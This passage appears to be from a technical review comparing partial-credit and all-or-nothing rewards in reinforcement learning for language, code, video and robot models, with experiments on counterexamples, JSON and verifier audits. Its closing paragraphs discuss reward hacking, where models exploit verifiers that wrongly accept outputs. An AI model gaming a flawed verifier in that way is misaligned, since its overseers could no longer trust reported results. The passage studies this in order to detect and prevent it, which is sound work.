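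To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues examined 392 groups of programs in which none was fully correct. They had a language model label each program as repairable or as a dead end, such as one with the wrong algorithm. Of the 318 groups that contained both kinds, 116 had a dead end that passed more tests than any repairable program. In 225 of the 392 groups, GRPO would have made some dead end more probable and some repairable program less probable.

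The pass-rate reward sped up early learning with GRPO on the main model. Using it for the first third of training and then switching to all-or-nothing gave 57.8% in 16 attempts, compared with 57.6% for all-or-nothing throughout. Both runs on this model solved about 77% of the training problems at least once, so a shortage of valid samples was probably less of an obstacle than on FlowFree.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that adding up test results favours progress on easy tests over progress on hard ones. It proposes correcting the weights and adding a reward for the whole program. Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight and got no better results than with an ordinary pass rate.

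### How a near miss can crowd out a valid output

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain mathematically why partial credit can delay success. They consider a softmax model in which each output $y$ has its own adjustable score and a probability $q(y)$. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward $J$, the score of an output changes at the rate

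$$q(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

Suppose the model produces the one valid output 1% of the time, a particular near miss 20% of the time, and otherwise one of many useless outputs. If the valid output earns 1 and the near miss earns 0.5, the expected reward is 0.11. The near miss's score then rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078, while the valid output's score rises at only 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.009. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the probability of the valid output initially falls. If the near miss earns nothing, the probability of the valid output rises from the start.

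Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay success for an arbitrarily long time if the valid output starts out rare enough. But exact gradients remove the main weakness of all-or-nothing rewards, because they include every output, even one that the model would almost never sample. Shang and colleagues also assume in their theorem that reinforcing one output does not directly help any other. A Sudoku board with one wrong cell shares 80 digits with a valid board, so reinforcing it may help the valid board too. They show that such similarity can prevent the delay.

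Another experiment trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy pairs of constraints, where one constraint might be to start the response with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only if both were satisfied. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. For some pairs with unequal starting rates, however, only partial credit worked. Unequal starting rates are therefore a reason to be wary of partial credit, but they don't reliably predict which reward will work better.

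### Counterexamples and the option to give up

Partial credit can also change what a model does when it should not answer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) built the SymCE data set from university-level theorems. They removed one hypothesis from each theorem and kept the altered theorems that were false. For each one, the model has to give a counterexample as a one-line Python expression, or write NONE if it finds none.

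One theorem gives a degree-four minimal polynomial for $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, provided that $a$, $b$ and $ab$ are not squares. Without the condition on $a$, the claim fails for $a=1$ and $b=2$, because $1+\sqrt{2}$ satisfies an equation of degree two.

Each false claim has its own verifier, a short program written by a language model. It checks whether the counterexample satisfies each remaining hypothesis and whether it makes the conclusion false. A valid counterexample has to do both. The partial-credit reward is

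$$r = 0.25\,h + 0.65\,c + 0.10\,f - 0.30\,g - 1.00\,e,$$

where $h$ is the share of hypotheses satisfied. The other terms are 1 or 0: $c$ for a false conclusion, $f$ for the right format, $g$ for giving up and $e$ for an expression that Python cannot evaluate. The other reward, which Zouak and colleagues call sparse, is just $r = c - e$.

| Output | Partial credit | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
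| Conclusion false, but one of two hypotheses broken | 0.875 | 1 |
| All hypotheses satisfied, but conclusion true | 0.35 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |

The sparse reward is therefore not a test of full validity. It ignores the hypotheses, so it gives full marks to some invalid counterexamples.

Zouak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 correct counterexamples and then applied GRPO with each reward. They tested the models on 201 false claims and on 347 true theorems, for which no counterexample exists.

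| Training | Right format | Valid counterexamples | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Supervised | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Supervised, then partial credit | 98% | 50% | 34% |
| Supervised, then sparse reward | 97% | 50% | 65% |

Supervised training taught the model the format of a counterexample much better than its content. The model had seen only false claims, so it learned to offer a counterexample to everything. Both rewards raised the share of valid counterexamples by the same amount, but the all-or-nothing reward restored far more of the model's ability to recognise true theorems.

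The result held in four training runs with different random seeds. Recognition averaged 33% with partial credit and 66% with the sparse reward, and the gap ranged from 22 to 42 percentage points. Valid counterexamples averaged 49% with partial credit and 46% with the sparse reward. The original model's 27% is less certain, because many of its answers were unfinished and counted as wrong. Under looser scoring, it reaches 86%, while the supervised model stays at 0%.

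Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to abstention. With partial credit, a failed attempt that satisfies the hypotheses earns 0.35 and giving up is penalized by 0.20, so the model learns to guess. The sparse reward is zero in both cases. The model gave up on 10% of the false claims after training with the sparse reward, compared with 2% after training with partial credit. Giving up on these claims is a mistake, because they have counterexamples. In the example with $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, the model trained with partial credit found the counterexample, while the model trained with the sparse reward wrote NONE.

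The paper attributes the difference to the credit for satisfied hypotheses, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of that credit. A failed attempt scores 0.55 more than giving up, with 0.25 coming from the credit and 0.30 from the penalty for giving up. The penalty alone would still make guessing score higher than giving up. A third run with partial credit and no penalty would show how much each contributes.

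The finding may not extend far beyond this setting. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the sparse reward's average lead shrank to 4 points, and partial credit did better in one of the four runs. In a single comparison on another model, Gemma-3-4B, the lead on this question was 6 points. The explanation also applies only to tasks where giving up is sometimes right. Every maze and FlowFree puzzle in Zhu and colleagues' data has a solution, so their model never needs to give up.

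### Locating the error

A verifier can often identify which rule an output broke and where. Training can use this information without giving a near miss any credit. If a Sudoku row contains two 4s, for instance, training could lower the probability of those two digits and leave the other 79 cells alone. The check may not reveal which 4 is wrong, but this update is still more precise than one that penalises the whole board.

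*CreFlow* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to videos of robots handling objects. A separate network converts each video into robot movements, so a small visual error can make the real task fail. For each task, a coding agent writes rules in temporal logic, a language for conditions on sequences of events. One rule might be that a drawer may move only while the robot grips it. Vision models track the objects, and the reward is 1 only if the video satisfies every rule.

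For each group of videos, the program collects the frames in which any video broke a rule and the image areas that contain the relevant objects. Training then changes the model's predictions only there. CreFlow builds on DiffusionNFT, which moves a model towards its successful samples and away from its failed ones. CreFlow also pulls each failed video towards the average of the successful videos in its group, but only in the selected areas.

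On eight simulated tasks with 100 attempts each, the robot's average success rate was 30.4% with the original video model, 42.4% after DiffusionNFT and 53.1% after CreFlow. Both methods used the same all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit cannot explain the difference between them. On three of the tasks, selecting the areas alone raised success from 36.0% to 43.0%, pulling failures towards the average alone raised it to 39.0%, and combining the two raised it to 49.3%.

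The average of several successful videos can be invalid. If a robot places a cup on the left in some videos and on the right in others, the average may show two faint cups. This may matter less here because all the videos in a group start from the same picture. If every video in a group fails, the method has no average to aim for.

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) traces violations found by a code checker back to the responsible tokens. Failed unit tests often can't be traced this way, so it spreads the penalty for them evenly over the code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on a set of basic programming problems, but this comparison does not separate the effect of locating errors from that of the rest of the training.

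### Layered rewards for JSON

Some constraints have a natural order. For example, a program must parse a JSON record before it can use the fields. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) train a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes in JSON, using a reward that sums scores for several layers of constraints. An output gets 1 point for valid syntax and 1 point for including all required field names. It gets up to 0.4 for standard formatting and up to 0.5 for agreement with the reference content, with a small deduction for unsuitable length.

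| Reward | Valid JSON | Required structure | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without syntax | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without field names | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without formatting | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Removing a layer of the reward mainly hurts performance on what that layer measures. Without the reward for field names, the model still wrote valid JSON but often left out required fields. The comparison with other training methods is less reliable, because Hu and Wu report results for a baseline that they later list as missing.

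This reward is a sum, so near misses also get credit. A recipe missing only its last brace can score 1.9 of 2.9 points. Gating would avoid this by counting the field names and content only if the JSON parses. If a mask is available during generation, it can guarantee valid syntax, and the reward can mainly measure the content.

### A procedure for choosing the reward

The first step is to estimate how often all-or-nothing rewards would provide a signal. This can be done by drawing as many samples as one GRPO group will contain for each of several hundred training inputs, then counting the groups with both valid and invalid outputs. The average validity rate is not enough, because a model that always solves half of its puzzles and never solves the others has a validity rate of 50%, but none of its groups would provide a signal.

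The all-or-nothing reward is the better choice if many groups are mixed. The experiments do not establish an exact threshold, but this reward worked on mazes with a starting success rate of 66% and failed on FlowFree with a starting rate of 2.4%. If few groups are mixed, adding easier inputs is worth trying before changing the reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), every baseline tested failed on a task that the model had never solved, but mixing in easier examples of the task let it learn from all-or-nothing rewards.

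If easier inputs are unavailable or do not help, the next option is partial credit with a large part of the reward reserved for full validity. If full validity earns 0.5 and the product of the two scores earns up to 0.5, then in the earlier group with one valid path and one near miss, the near miss's advantage falls from +1.67 to +0.84 and the valid path's rises from +1.79 to +2.36. The validity bonus has no effect in groups without a valid output, so it makes sense to switch to the all-or-nothing reward once successes become common.

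Before training, it helps to calculate the reward by hand for some useless outputs, such as an unchanged picture, a maze with every corridor filled, or an answer that gives up. If giving up can be right, it also helps to include inputs without a solution and reward the model for recognising them.

An evaluation should include the validity rate on new inputs, whichever reward is used. A Sokoban model could reach an average reward of 0.975 without solving any puzzles if each video contained one illegal move in 20. If the model is allowed to give up, the evaluation should also include how often it does so on inputs that have a solution.

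A final step is to audit the verifier on the model's outputs. Zouak and colleagues had a mathematically trained author judge 177 attempted counterexamples. The verifier had accepted 101, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. With two errors in 101 acceptances, the true rate of wrong acceptances could plausibly be as high as about 7%. Ni and colleagues compared their video verifier's judgments with the outcomes of 100 simulated robot runs and found 91% agreement.

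Wrongly accepted outputs can do more damage than these averages suggest. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and once in 100 attempts gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Both answers earn the same reward, so the optimum under a KL penalty keeps their ratio, with ten of these wrong answers for every correct one. An audit should therefore include accepted outputs for hard inputs, where valid outputs are rare.

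The reward curve cannot replace such checks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted outputs. In their experiments, using additional correctness checks to adjust the training reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, even when they checked only some of the outputs.

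Auditing a verifier before training can also indicate which kind of reward hacking to watch for. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V (2026) weakened an exact verifier in seven ways, trained models against each version, and scored every output with the exact verifier. The faulty verifier's errors, combined with how often the reward reached its maximum in a short pilot run, predicted which kind of reward hacking would appear.
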